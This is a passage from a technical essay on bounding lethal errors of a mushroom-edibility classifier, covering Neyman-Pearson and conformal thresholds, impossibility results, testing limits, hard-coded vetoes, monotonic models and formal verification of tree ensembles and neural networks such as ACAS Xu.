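Their paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world where its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can, again if it can ask a mentor and transfer knowledge between similar situations. Its total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In the bandit task, an agent could meet this standard for regret despite any number of poisonings, as long as they became rarer, because it always continued to the next mushroom. If death is permanent, an agent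 that dies on day 10 of 10,000 loses the rewards of the remaining 9,990 days, so it can meet the standard only if its chance of dying early becomes very small.

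## Can data guarantee an upper limit on lethal errors?

The cautious learners in the previous section never call a poisonous mushroom edible as long as their assumptions hold, such as the true rule being on a list. Statistical methods give a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. A developer can take any trained classifier, even a bad one, and use held-out poisonous mushrooms to set its threshold so that its miss rate stays under a chosen limit.

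### Capping the miss rate

*Neyman-Pearson classification*, named after two statisticians who used the same idea in hypothesis testing, caps the miss rate and then accepts as many edible mushrooms as that cap allows. A cost-based threshold weighs the two kinds of error against each other but doesn't cap the rate of either.

If a threshold is set so that the classifier only just meets a 5% cap on missed poisonous mushrooms in one sample, the true miss rate is about as likely to be above the cap as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 records each, with two overlapping classes, and set a threshold on each one. They knew the true error rates because they had chosen the distributions, and about half of the thresholds gave a rate above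 5%. Cross-validation, which here averaged the error over five separate parts of the data, did no better.

Their own procedure leaves a margin:

1. Set aside half of the poisonous mushrooms, and train any classifier on the rest together with the edible ones.
2. Use the classifier to compute a *poison score* for each held-out mushroom, with higher scores for those more likely to be poisonous.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
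4. Choose a rank *m*, and answer "edible" only for new mushrooms that score below the *m*-th lowest score.

Raising *m* clears more edible mushrooms but makes the true miss rate more likely to exceed the cap, α. With *n* held-out poisonous mushrooms, the chance of exceeding the cap is at most the probability of seeing *m* − 1 or fewer misses among *n* mushrooms when the true rate is exactly α. The developer picks the highest *m* that keeps this probability at or below δ, the accepted chance of failure.

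With 999 held-out mushrooms and a 1% cap, a cut-off at the fifth lowest score has a 2.9% chance of breaking the cap, and one at the sixth lowest has a 6.6% chance. A developer who wants 95% confidence therefore uses the fifth.

The strictest possible choice is *m* = 1, which fails with probability (1 − α) to the power of *n*. If even that is above δ, the procedure can't give the guarantee at all, so the developer needs at least

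ln(δ)/ln(1 − α)

held-out poisonous mushrooms. For a 5% cap with 95% confidence, this is 59. (Tong and colleagues also give 45 and 29 for two other settings, but they swap them. A 5% cap with 90% confidence needs 45, and a 10% cap with 95% confidence needs 29.) *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that there is no such minimum for the training data. A badly trained classifier still gets a valid cut-off, but it will clear few edible mushrooms.

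The method offers little when dangerous cases are rare. Tong and colleagues tried it on 6,365 records for forecasting state-led mass killings, only 60 of which were followed by a mass killing that began the next year. With half of the 60 held out, the lowest cap they could have supported with 90% confidence was 7.4%. They suggested 20%, provided users would accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. The procedure is still in use. For example, *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to data in the form of multi-dimensional arrays.

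### The conformal version

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that derive guarantees from the rank of a new case among held-out ones. For a 1% limit on the miss rate, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Compute the poison scores of 999 held-out poisonous mushrooms and sort them.
2. Answer "edible" only if a new mushroom scores below the tenth lowest.

To prove this, suppose the next mushroom is poisonous and add its score to the list, which now has 1,000 entries. If the new mushroom is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places. The classifier calls the mushroom edible only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

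In general, the cut-off is at rank α × (*n* + 1), rounded down. That rank must be at least 1, so the method needs at least 1/α − 1 poisonous mushrooms, about a third as many as the Neyman-Pearson procedure:

| Limit on the miss rate | Conformal minimum | Neyman-Pearson minimum, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

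With the minimum number, the cut-off depends only on the lowest-scoring poisonous mushroom. One edible mushroom mislabelled "poisonous" could lower the cut-off so far that the classifier clears almost no mushrooms.

The conformal method needs fewer mushrooms because its guarantee is weaker. The 1% is an average over the draw of the held-out mushrooms as well as over the new ones. If many developers each collected their own 999 mushrooms and used the tenth-lowest score as the cut-off, their classifiers would have an average miss rate of 1%. But about 46% of the classifiers would have a true miss rate above 1%, and one in 20 would have a rate above roughly 1.6%. With 999 mushrooms, the obvious method would also choose the tenth-lowest score. With the Neyman-Pearson cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, only 2.9% of developers would exceed the cap, and the average miss rate would be 0.5%. However,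 the classifier would no longer clear edible mushrooms that score between the fifth and tenth lowest.

For an app, the Neyman-Pearson promise seems better. Its developer sets the cut-off once, so an unlucky draw affects every user.

### Warning systems for cars and robots

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a conformal method to decide when a machine should warn its operator. In their driving experiments, a program predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted for direction of travel. They set the cut-off using only cases that turned out to be unsafe, just as the developer of a mushroom classifier would use only poisonous mushrooms.

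One test used driving records, with 50 to 70 unsafe cases to set the cut-off. The average share of dangers missed over 100 random splits stayed within the theoretical limit. False alarms were well below 1%. On a robot that picks up objects, a 5% limit on misses produced 5% misses and 11% false alarms. Raising the limit to 10% increased misses to 10% and reduced false alarms to 4%.

They then replaced the robot's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, as the proof guarantees, but the system gave a warning in 90% to 95% of the safe cases.

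A limit on the miss rate protects a forager only if the classifier can also recognise edible mushrooms. A classifier with random scores and a 5% limit would clear about 5% of the edible mushrooms and 5% of the poisonous ones. It would meet the limit, yet poisonous mushrooms would be as common among those it cleared as in the wood. Suppose instead that half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous and a classifier has a 1% miss rate. If it clears 80% of the edible mushrooms, 1.2% of the mushrooms it clears are poisonous. If it clears only 10% of the edible ones, 9.1% are poisonous.

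The limit stays valid when poisonous mushrooms become more or less common, as long as the mix of poisonous species stays the same, because only poisonous mushrooms determine the cut-off. Luo and colleagues deleted safe cases from their data to change the proportions and found no real difference in performance.

The conformal guarantee applies to each new case separately, so misses can come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that these clusters matter little to a driver, who will rarely be in more than one near-collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. A forager is more like the company, because ten death caps from the same spot look alike and a classifier that misses one will probably miss the others.

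Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014 in miss rates between random splits at a 6% limit, which they describe as very small. This is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so some splits must have had miss rates well above 6%. Part of this spread comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test.

They also say that the number of examples needed grows with 1/α² for a guarantee with a stated confidence, but only with 1/α for their own guarantee. The 1/α² growth holds for the general-purpose bound they use, which requires about 600 examples for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, even if the classifier misses none of them. Tong and colleagues' exact calculation requires only 59 for the same limit and confidence.

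### When some misses are worse than others

These methods count a missed death cap the same as a missed mushroom that only causes vomiting. *Conformal risk control* extends the guarantee to any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could assign a loss of 1 to missing a deadly species and 0.1 to missing a milder one.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, states the method's three conditions. The held-out and new cases must be exchangeable, the loss must never rise as the system becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must meet the limit. A mushroom classifier satisfies the last two, because lowering the cut-off can only change answers from "edible" to "poisonous", and the lowest cut-off labels every mushroom "poisonous".

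The developer then chooses the least cautious cut-off for which (total held-out loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) is within the limit. With 999 poisonous mushrooms and a limit of 0.01, the total loss can be at most 9, which could be nine deadly misses, 90 milder ones or a mixture. The expected loss on the next poisonous mushroom is then at most 0.01. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on this guarantee to choose safe actions for a program. If every miss has a loss of 1, the rule again sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score.

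The risk among cleared mushrooms doesn't satisfy the second condition. In the earlier example of an app that cleared 884 mushrooms, withholding 300 edible ones raised this risk from 0.23% to 0.34%. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the original method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases. The paper proves guarantees for a wider class of algorithms and applies them to image classifiers that abstain.

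The wider guarantee can require millions of examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the true risk may exceed the limit by an amount of the order of √(ln(*k*)/*n*), where *k* is the number of cut-offs the developer tries and *n* is the number of examples. For 100 cut-offs and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, the excess is 6.8 percentage points, which makes a 1% limit meaningless. Reducing the excess to 0.1 points would take about 4.6 million examples.

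A developer can also require that the limit hold with a stated confidence, as in Neyman-Pearson classification. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for models that describe images, by deleting doubtful claims from their answers. Here too, the share of false claims can rise when the program deletes a true one. The paper also shows that checking many cut-offs at once loosens the limit. Tests that each use a 10% limit and a 10% chance of failure support a joint limit of 17%.

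### A species can hide inside the average

All these limits are averages over poisonous mushrooms, so both methods can meet them even if the classifier calls most specimens of one poisonous species edible. If a species makes up 0.5% of poisonous finds and looks so much like an edible mushroom that it scores lower than every other poisonous species, about five of the 999 held-out mushrooms will belong to it. The conformal cut-off, at the tenth-lowest score, is above all five, so the classifier will call practically every specimen of this species edible. Other species use up the rest of the 1% allowance. With the Neyman-Pearson cut-off, at the fifth-lowest score, the classifier will still call most specimens of this species edible.

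One remedy is to limit the miss rate for each species separately. The developer uses held-out specimens of each poisonous species to find a cut-off for that species. Since a new mushroom's species is unknown, the app has to apply the lowest of these cut-offs to every mushroom. Each species on the list then has a miss rate of at most 1%.

With 100 poisonous species, this takes 9,900 held-out mushrooms by the conformal method and 29,900 by the Neyman-Pearson method. The Neyman-Pearson figure gives 95% confidence for each species separately. For 95% confidence in all 100 at once, a developer can allow each species a 0.05% probability of failure, which takes 757 specimens per species, or 75,700 in total. Rare species are also hard to find. A random collection would need about 59,800 poisonous mushrooms to include 299 of a species that makes up 0.5% of poisonous finds, and about three million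 if the species makes up one in 10,000. Mycologists could shorten the work by searching where the species grows.

Such limits also make the classifier less useful, because the cut-off for every species has to be strict enough for the poisonous species that most resembles an edible one. They guarantee nothing for a species with no held-out specimens.

Groups based on visible features are easier to use, because an app can tell whether a user has entered "grows on wood" and apply a cut-off specific to those mushrooms. For cases that belong to several groups, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, propose applying the most cautious of the groups' limits.

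### Why no guarantee can cover every mushroom

A forager wants a guarantee about the mushroom in her hand, rather than an average over a group. Without further assumptions, no useful method can provide one. Barber and colleagues credit the original proof to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). The proof concerns predicted ranges for a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, and shows that ranges with such a guarantee for each individual would have to be infinitely wide on average.

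The same reasoning applies to a mushroom whose description matches no held-out mushroom. The data can't rule out that mushrooms with this description are deadly. A method that guarantees a miss rate of at most 1% for every description, whatever the truth is, must therefore label this one edible no more than 1% of the time. When descriptions include exact measurements such as cap diameter, practically every new mushroom has a description that nobody has recorded, so the method would label no more than about 1% of edible mushrooms as edible.

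The argument depends on continuous features. With a short list of yes-or-no features, a developer could in principle collect enough mushrooms with every combination of those features, but this would not be possible with the 22 features in the 1987 records.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, covering every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population, including groups that nobody has defined in advance. They proved that no method can do essentially better than tightening the overall limit enough to cover the worst case, in which all the misses fall in one group. To keep the miss rate at or below 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of poisonous mushrooms, the developer would need an overall miss rate of 0.01%. Guaranteeing this with 95% confidence takes 29,956 held-out poisonous mushrooms, and the stricter cut-off would reject many more edible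 ones.

Guarantees are still possible for a limited collection of groups, but they require more examples as the collection becomes more flexible. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still treats the strict individual guarantee as impossible and cites similar impossibility proofs for estimates of an average or a median.

Assuming that similar mushrooms are about equally safe would get around the proof, but that assumption fits mushrooms poorly, as the previous section explained.

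### Building the limit into training

So far the developer has trained the classifier first and set the cut-off afterwards. Training can instead take the limit into account, which may produce a classifier that clears more edible mushrooms at the same miss rate.

A miss rate is hard to limit during training because it changes in jumps. Most programs learn by making small changes to a model's weights that reduce the loss, but a tiny change usually leaves every answer as it was, so the miss rate doesn't show which changes would help. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, treat the problem as a game between two players. The first adjusts the model to reduce its errors plus a penalty for missed cases, using a smooth substitute for the miss rate. The second raises the penalty when the real miss rate is above the limit and lowers it when the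 rate is below. A classifier that meets the limit on its training data can still exceed it on new mushrooms, so the developer also needs held-out data.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) combines training with conformal risk control. In tests on marking tumours in medical images, it kept the miss rate within the chosen limits and reduced false alarms by 23% to 42% on average.

### What a floor of 95% costs

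A study of maize photographs shows the drawback of a strict limit. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) used 23,804 pictures that farmers in Kenya had taken for crop insurance. The researchers required the system to detect at least 95% of damaged crops because a farmer whose losses are missed gets no payment, whereas a false alarm only causes an unnecessary review.

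Their first network separates healthy crops from damaged ones, and a second identifies the damage as drought or weeds. They didn't train the first network with a rate constraint. Instead, they saved a version after each of 30 rounds of training, tried many thresholds on each, and considered only versions that could detect at least 95% of damaged crops while recognising at least 40% of healthy ones. From these they chose the version whose damage reports were most often correct. These were its results on the validation set at six thresholds:

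| Threshold | Damaged crops missed | Healthy crops recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.0% | 81.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 65.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 9.5% |

At the main setting, 0.5, the system recognised only 42.4% of healthy crops. That share then falls steeply, to less than 10% when the miss rate is reduced from 2.6% to 0.3%. A mushroom classifier with the same trade-off would have to reject almost every mushroom long before it reached a miss rate of one in a million.

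The 42.4% figure somewhat overstates how much the 95% floor reduces recognition of healthy crops, since the system detected 97.4% of the damage at that setting. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 would have brought detection closer to the floor and, by interpolation, recognised about 54% of healthy crops.

Hagbe and colleagues got even better results from a simpler method, lowering the threshold of an ordinary classifier trained without any floor. On the test set it detected 96.5% of damaged crops and recognised 62.2% of healthy ones. They reject it partly because it marks 80.8% of the photographs as damaged, so the second network would still have to process most of them. But their own system sends 86.4% to the second network on the same test set. Their stronger reason is that the ordinary classifier became worse at identifying drought when they blurred the pictures and changed the colours,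 while their second network, which still received clear pictures, did not.

The 95% floor is also only a measured result on the validation set, with no stated confidence level. A 5% limit allows 130 misses among the set's roughly 2,600 damaged crops. To ensure the 5% limit with 95% confidence, the Neyman-Pearson procedure would allow roughly 110, only a slightly stricter limit. That calculation treats the photographs as independent, but some may show the same plot at different times.

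### What testing alone can't show

A 5% limit is easy to verify with 2,600 examples. A limit of one in a million requires three million poisonous mushrooms, some 2,650 times as many as were in the final evaluation of FungiCLEF 2023.

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate such a rate, according to two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For 95% confidence, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

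Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, if nothing else is known about it, a system that has run for a period without failures has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Similarly, a classifier that has caught 3,000 poisonous mushrooms in a row has about a 50% chance of catching the next 3,000, assuming every miss rate was equally likely beforehand. If the developer finds a miss and retrains the classifier, the count of consecutive catches starts again from zero.

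Combining several checks could reduce the testing needed if their errors are independent. Two such classifiers that each miss one poisonous mushroom in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million, and testing each separately takes 2,995 mushrooms. But Butler and Finelli objected that tests of a feasible length can't establish independence either. Two photo classifiers will probably both be wrong about the same look-alike species, and measuring how often they fail together would again take three million mushrooms. Independence is more believable if the second check uses different evidence, such as a laboratory test for the toxin.

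A developer could also focus testing on the hardest mushrooms. If all the misses come from look-alikes that make up 1% of poisonous finds, an overall limit of one in a million allows a miss rate of one in 10,000 among the look-alikes. About 30,000 look-alikes would be enough to test that. This makes the required sample 100 times smaller, but only if the classifier never misses any of the other 99%, which is again too strong a claim to test.

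The most promising reply is to combine testing with other evidence. Littlewood and others later developed ways to do this, using both a record of successful tests and reasons to believe that a system has no faults. Suppose a developer has good grounds for being 90% sure that a classifier never misses a poisonous mushroom, and it then catches 3,000 out of 3,000. Even if the developer assigns the remaining 10% to whichever miss rate gives the worst result, the expected miss rate is about one in 76,000. Testing alone would have supported a limit of only one in 1,000. But the 90% has to come from something other than the test, such as a proof about how the program works.

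## Can a lethal recommendation be ruled out by construction?

No feasible amount of testing can show that a classifier errs less than once in a million mushrooms. But some properties of a classifier don't need testing because they follow from how the program works. If a developer adds a line of code that returns "poisonous" whenever a user enters a foul odour, anyone who reads the code can be certain that the app will never call a mushroom with that entry edible.

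That line is a hard constraint, unlike a penalty in training. With a penalty, the developer might add 1,000 to the training loss for each foul-smelling record that the classifier calls edible. Training will probably produce a classifier that incurs no penalty on the training records. But the classifier may still call a foul-smelling mushroom edible if its other features never occurred together in those records. Training will also favor a classifier that violates the rule if the violation prevents more than 1,000 other errors.

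### Overriding the classifier

The line of code about odour is a *veto*. The classifier computes its answer as usual, and the veto replaces it with "poisonous" if the description meets the condition. The proof concerns only the veto, so it holds for any classifier, including a neural network that nobody understands. A veto also can't create a false-edible error, since it only changes "edible" to "poisonous". It does label edible mushrooms as poisonous if they meet the condition. In the 1987 records, a veto on foul odours would mislabel no edible mushrooms, because none has a foul odour.

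A developer can also build the condition into a neural network, as a final layer that moves the output into a permitted set. Suppose the network gives a foul-smelling mushroom probabilities of 0.70 for "edible", 0.20 for "poisonous" and 0.10 for "ask an expert", and the layer caps "edible" at 0.01 when the odour is foul. The layer returns the nearest permitted probabilities, which are 0.01, 0.545 and 0.445, and the app answers "poisonous".

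For a single rule, a layer has the same effect as a veto. It is more useful when an output has several parts that must agree. A species classifier might give an edible species 45%, the death cap 30% and the destroying angel 25%. The most probable species is edible, but the two poisonous species add up to 55%. A final layer can add up the probabilities of all the poisonous species and block the answer "edible" unless the total is below a limit.

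If such a layer forces the answer "poisonous" for every foul-smelling record during training, those records add nothing to the loss, and the network learns nothing from them. In the 1987 data, all but 120 of the poisonous records have a telltale odour, so a layer that handled the rest would leave the network only those 120 poisonous records to learn from. If a forager with a cold then entered "no odour" for a foul-smelling mushroom, the answer might come from a network that had hardly learned any other warning signs. It seems better to train the network without the odour feature and add the veto afterwards.

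### Danger signs that only count one way

In a *monotonic* model, adding a danger sign never lowers the poison score. Ordinary models can break this rule by accident. If the only five training mushrooms with a brown cap and a sac at the base happened to be edible, a decision tree could learn that a sac makes a brown mushroom safer.

The simplest monotonic model adds up points for danger signs and never gives a sign negative points. A neural network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative and no node's output falls when its input rises.

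Monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee that a single danger sign is enough to reject a mushroom. Suppose a foul odour scores 4 points, a sac 3 and white gills 2, and the classifier calls a mushroom poisonous at 5 points or more. A mushroom whose only danger sign is its odour scores 4, so the classifier calls it edible.

But monotonicity makes such gaps easy to find. With 22 yes-or-no danger signs, 2²¹ = 2,097,152 descriptions include a foul odour. The developer needs to check only the one with no other danger sign, because all the others score at least as high. Raising the points for odour from 4 to 5 closes the gap for that description and therefore for all the others. This shortcut works only for features with a clear direction. A brown cap doesn't by itself suggest danger or safety, so if cap colour affected the score, the developer would have to repeat the check for each colour.

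### Checking a decision tree leaf by leaf

If a model isn't monotonic, a developer can still use *formal verification* to search its whole input space for a violation. When the search succeeds, it produces either a proof that no input breaks the condition or an example of one that does.

A decision tree is the easiest case. Take this invented one:

1. Does the flesh bruise? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
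2. Is the spore print green? If so, answer "poisonous". If not, answer "edible".
3. What is the odour? If foul, answer "poisonous". If almond, answer "edible". If there is none, go to question 4.
4. Does it grow in woods? If so, answer "poisonous". If not, answer "edible".

The condition to check is that the tree never calls a foul-smelling mushroom edible. Every mushroom ends at exactly one *leaf*, or final answer, so the developer only has to list the leaves that answer "edible" and ask whether a foul-smelling mushroom can arrive there:

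| Path to an "edible" leaf | Can a foul-smelling mushroom get there? |
|---|---|
| Bruises, spore print not green | Yes, because this path never tests odour |
| Doesn't bruise, smells of almond | No |
| Doesn't bruise, no odour, not in woods | No |

The first path is a violation. The four features allow 24 descriptions, of which eight include a foul odour, and the tree classifies two of those eight as edible. A test would reveal the fault only if the test data included at least one of those two descriptions. A random test set probably wouldn't, because it comes from the same source as the training records, and a training program typically leaves out a question when no training record requires it.

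The developer repairs the tree by replacing the faulty leaf with a question about odour, which leads to "poisonous" if the odour is foul and "edible" otherwise. All three paths to "edible" now exclude foul odours, so the condition holds for every possible description. The repair changes the answer for two of the 24 descriptions.

### From one tree to many

Repairing one tree doesn't repair a random forest or any other *ensemble* of trees. If three trees vote and two never test odour, those two can outvote the third.

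To verify an ensemble, a program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with six leaves each have 216 combinations, but 100 trees with 50 leaves each have about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹. Many are impossible because they would require, say, a cap that is both white and brown, but the rest are still far too many to list.

Verification programs therefore calculate limits on the ensemble's output. Suppose each leaf carries a number, and the ensemble answers "edible" if the numbers from its trees add up to more than zero. The program finds the highest number that a foul-smelling mushroom could receive from each tree. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.9, the total can't exceed −0.2, which proves that the ensemble never calls such a mushroom edible.

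If the last number were −0.5, the limit would be 0.2 and the question would stay open, because there might be no mushroom that reaches all three leaves. The program would then split the mushrooms into groups, such as white caps and brown caps, and calculate a limit for each. A smaller group can reach fewer leaves, so its limit is usually tighter. The program keeps splitting until it has a proof for every group or finds a real violation.

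In the worst case, this takes impractically long. Each tree can represent one condition in a logic puzzle, so finding an input that satisfies all the trees means solving the puzzle, and no known method is fast for every such puzzle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved by a similar argument that verifying a common type of neural network is just as hard, but still verified some networks for aircraft.

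### Verifying an aircraft's collision warnings

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise a weak or strong left or right turn, or to report "clear of conflict". Its developers had stored the right advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that total less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work on such systems had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every distance and angle.

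Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which nodes pass on their inputs and which output zero reduces the network to simple linear formulas that standard methods can check. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes and corrects them one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases, trying each separately, only after correcting that node five times. After splitting about a tenth of the nodes, it could often settle the rest without further splitting.

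Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
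| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a given region | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Properties 3 and 4 are the closest to a mushroom rule, since a false "clear of conflict" is like a false "edible". The program proved them in all 84 checks.

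The violation of property 8 was a case where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the developers would have to correct it by retraining. But the 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which can be reasonable even when the other aircraft is far away. The fault was in the property, and a developer who writes a careless rule about mushrooms can make the same mistake.

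The proofs have two gaps. The program rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. They also proved only what the networks advise, leaving it to later work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

### How large a network can be verified?

Developers of verification programs have competed every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. Like the method for tree ensembles, it calculates limits on the output and splits the problem when those limits are too loose.

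The ACAS Xu networks are still on the list of problems, but verification seems to have become much faster. Reluplex needed 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks, or about 2.7 hours each. The 2026 competition allowed an average of less than two minutes per question.

Those networks have about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, but its inclusion doesn't mean that anyone can verify it in general. Size is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Some questions about the classifier involve changes to a single pixel, while others let all 150,528 input values vary.

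The questions that the organisers' contributors left out as too easy provide better evidence. For two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, they removed the pictures for which a basic method could prove that small changes wouldn't alter the answer. Proofs about some individual pictures are therefore routine at that size, at least for networks trained with verification in mind. Vision transformers have a more complicated design and are harder to verify. The contributors shrank theirs to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and these networks classify only about 60% of test pictures correctly.

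Such proofs also cover much less than a forager needs. A typical one shows that the answer for one photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a death cap, so the rule "never call a photograph of a death cap edible" doesn't give a verifier a set of inputs to search.

One problem in the competition avoids a similar difficulty by using a second network to generate pictures. This network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance, so the verifier searches the five numbers instead of the pixels. A developer could try this with generated pictures of death caps, but the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

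An app that has users choose features from menus, as KabuTeach does, avoids this difficulty because its possible inputs are easy to list. A veto is then enough to enforce a rule about single descriptions. Verification is more useful for rules that compare descriptions, such as "measuring the cap 1 cm too wide never turns 'poisonous' into 'edible'". The 2026 competition includes such rules, including monotonicity in the aircraft networks. A verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once to compare any two inputs, and Katz and colleagues managed this only with small networks.

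The verification program can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In earlier years, its allowance for rounding let two contradictory results both count as correct. The 2026 rules tightened the allowance but did not completely solve the problem. Some programs also report more than they can prove. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and can report that a property holds when it finds none, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, can use conformal prediction for large networks, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

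### Turning suspected errors into refusals

A *runtime wrapper* blocks a classifier's answers when they look wrong, so that the system abstains. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli built one called SPROUT, described in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023). It computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, whether other classifiers agree, and how unusual the case is compared with the training data. A random forest then uses these measures to release or block the answer. The researchers trained the forest on more than 13 million cases from 29 data sets and tested it on 1.8 million from four others. The data came mostly from computer security.

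In the best result, a simple classifier was wrong on 22.63% of cases. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its answers, and none of the rest were wrong. In a weaker result, a decision tree was wrong on 14.8% of cases, and SPROUT only halved that rate. About 40% of the tree's answers that SPROUT withheld were correct, so the share of all cases that got a correct answer fell from 85.2% to 80.2%.

The best result is probably partly due to the stronger classifiers inside the wrapper. One of the most important measures is whether a generally good classifier agrees with the one being checked. This works well if the classifier being checked is much weaker, but it would help less with a look-alike mushroom that both misclassify.

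SPROUT's one guarantee is that it adds no wrong answers, because it can only withhold answers. The number of errors it catches is measured rather than guaranteed, and no confidence level is stated for it.

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal arrangement that can follow any model. The model's output goes to an optimisation step, which chooses the best action that satisfies the user's constraints. For mushrooms, the actions could be "edible", "poisonous" and "ask an expert", and the step would choose the permitted action with the lowest loss.

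The step can exactly enforce a constraint on information the program has, such as the odour the user entered. But nobody can compute from a description whether a mushroom is actually poisonous. For such cases, Kim and colleagues use a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of a violation to stay below a limit. A separate safety classifier predicts whether each case is safe, and labelled examples are used to estimate how often it is wrong. If it classifies 5,000 of the examples as safe and two of those are poisonous, the estimated risk is 0.04%. The full method adds a safety margin because the same examples also influence training.

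They prove that the limit holds under certain conditions. In tests, they report outcomes up to 28 times safer than those of earlier methods in production planning, 140 times safer with a simulated robot and 3 times safer in text generation, all at similar performance. For mushrooms, the limit would apply to the risk among those cleared as safe to eat. That risk varies from wood to wood, so labelled examples from one wood could be misleading in another. The optimisation step may be exact, but the guarantee about poison is statistical.

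### When the description is wrong

The central objection to hard constraints is that they apply to a mushroom's description, which may not match the mushroom someone eats. If foragers fail to notice the odour of 2% of foul-smelling mushrooms, and the classifier clears half of those, then 1% of foul-smelling mushrooms are cleared even though the veto on foul odour works perfectly. The guarantee for actual mushrooms is therefore statistical, and it depends on how well people can smell.

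A developer can make the rule more tolerant of users' mistakes. The app could accept "not sure" as an answer about odour and treat it like "foul". It could also veto every description that differs from a death cap's in one feature. With the features of the 1987 records, each description has roughly 80 or more neighbours that differ in one feature, and thousands that differ in two, so allowing for more mistakes would reject more edible mushrooms.

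Wider margins don't help with a dangerous species that nobody has listed. Duch's rules, for example, treat every mushroom they don't describe as safe. A complete list of dangers is out of reach. Bever, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral flow immunoassay (LFIA) for the detection of lethal amatoxins from mushrooms*, note that mycologists have named more than 10,000 species of mushrooms and that these are probably only 1% of all fungi.

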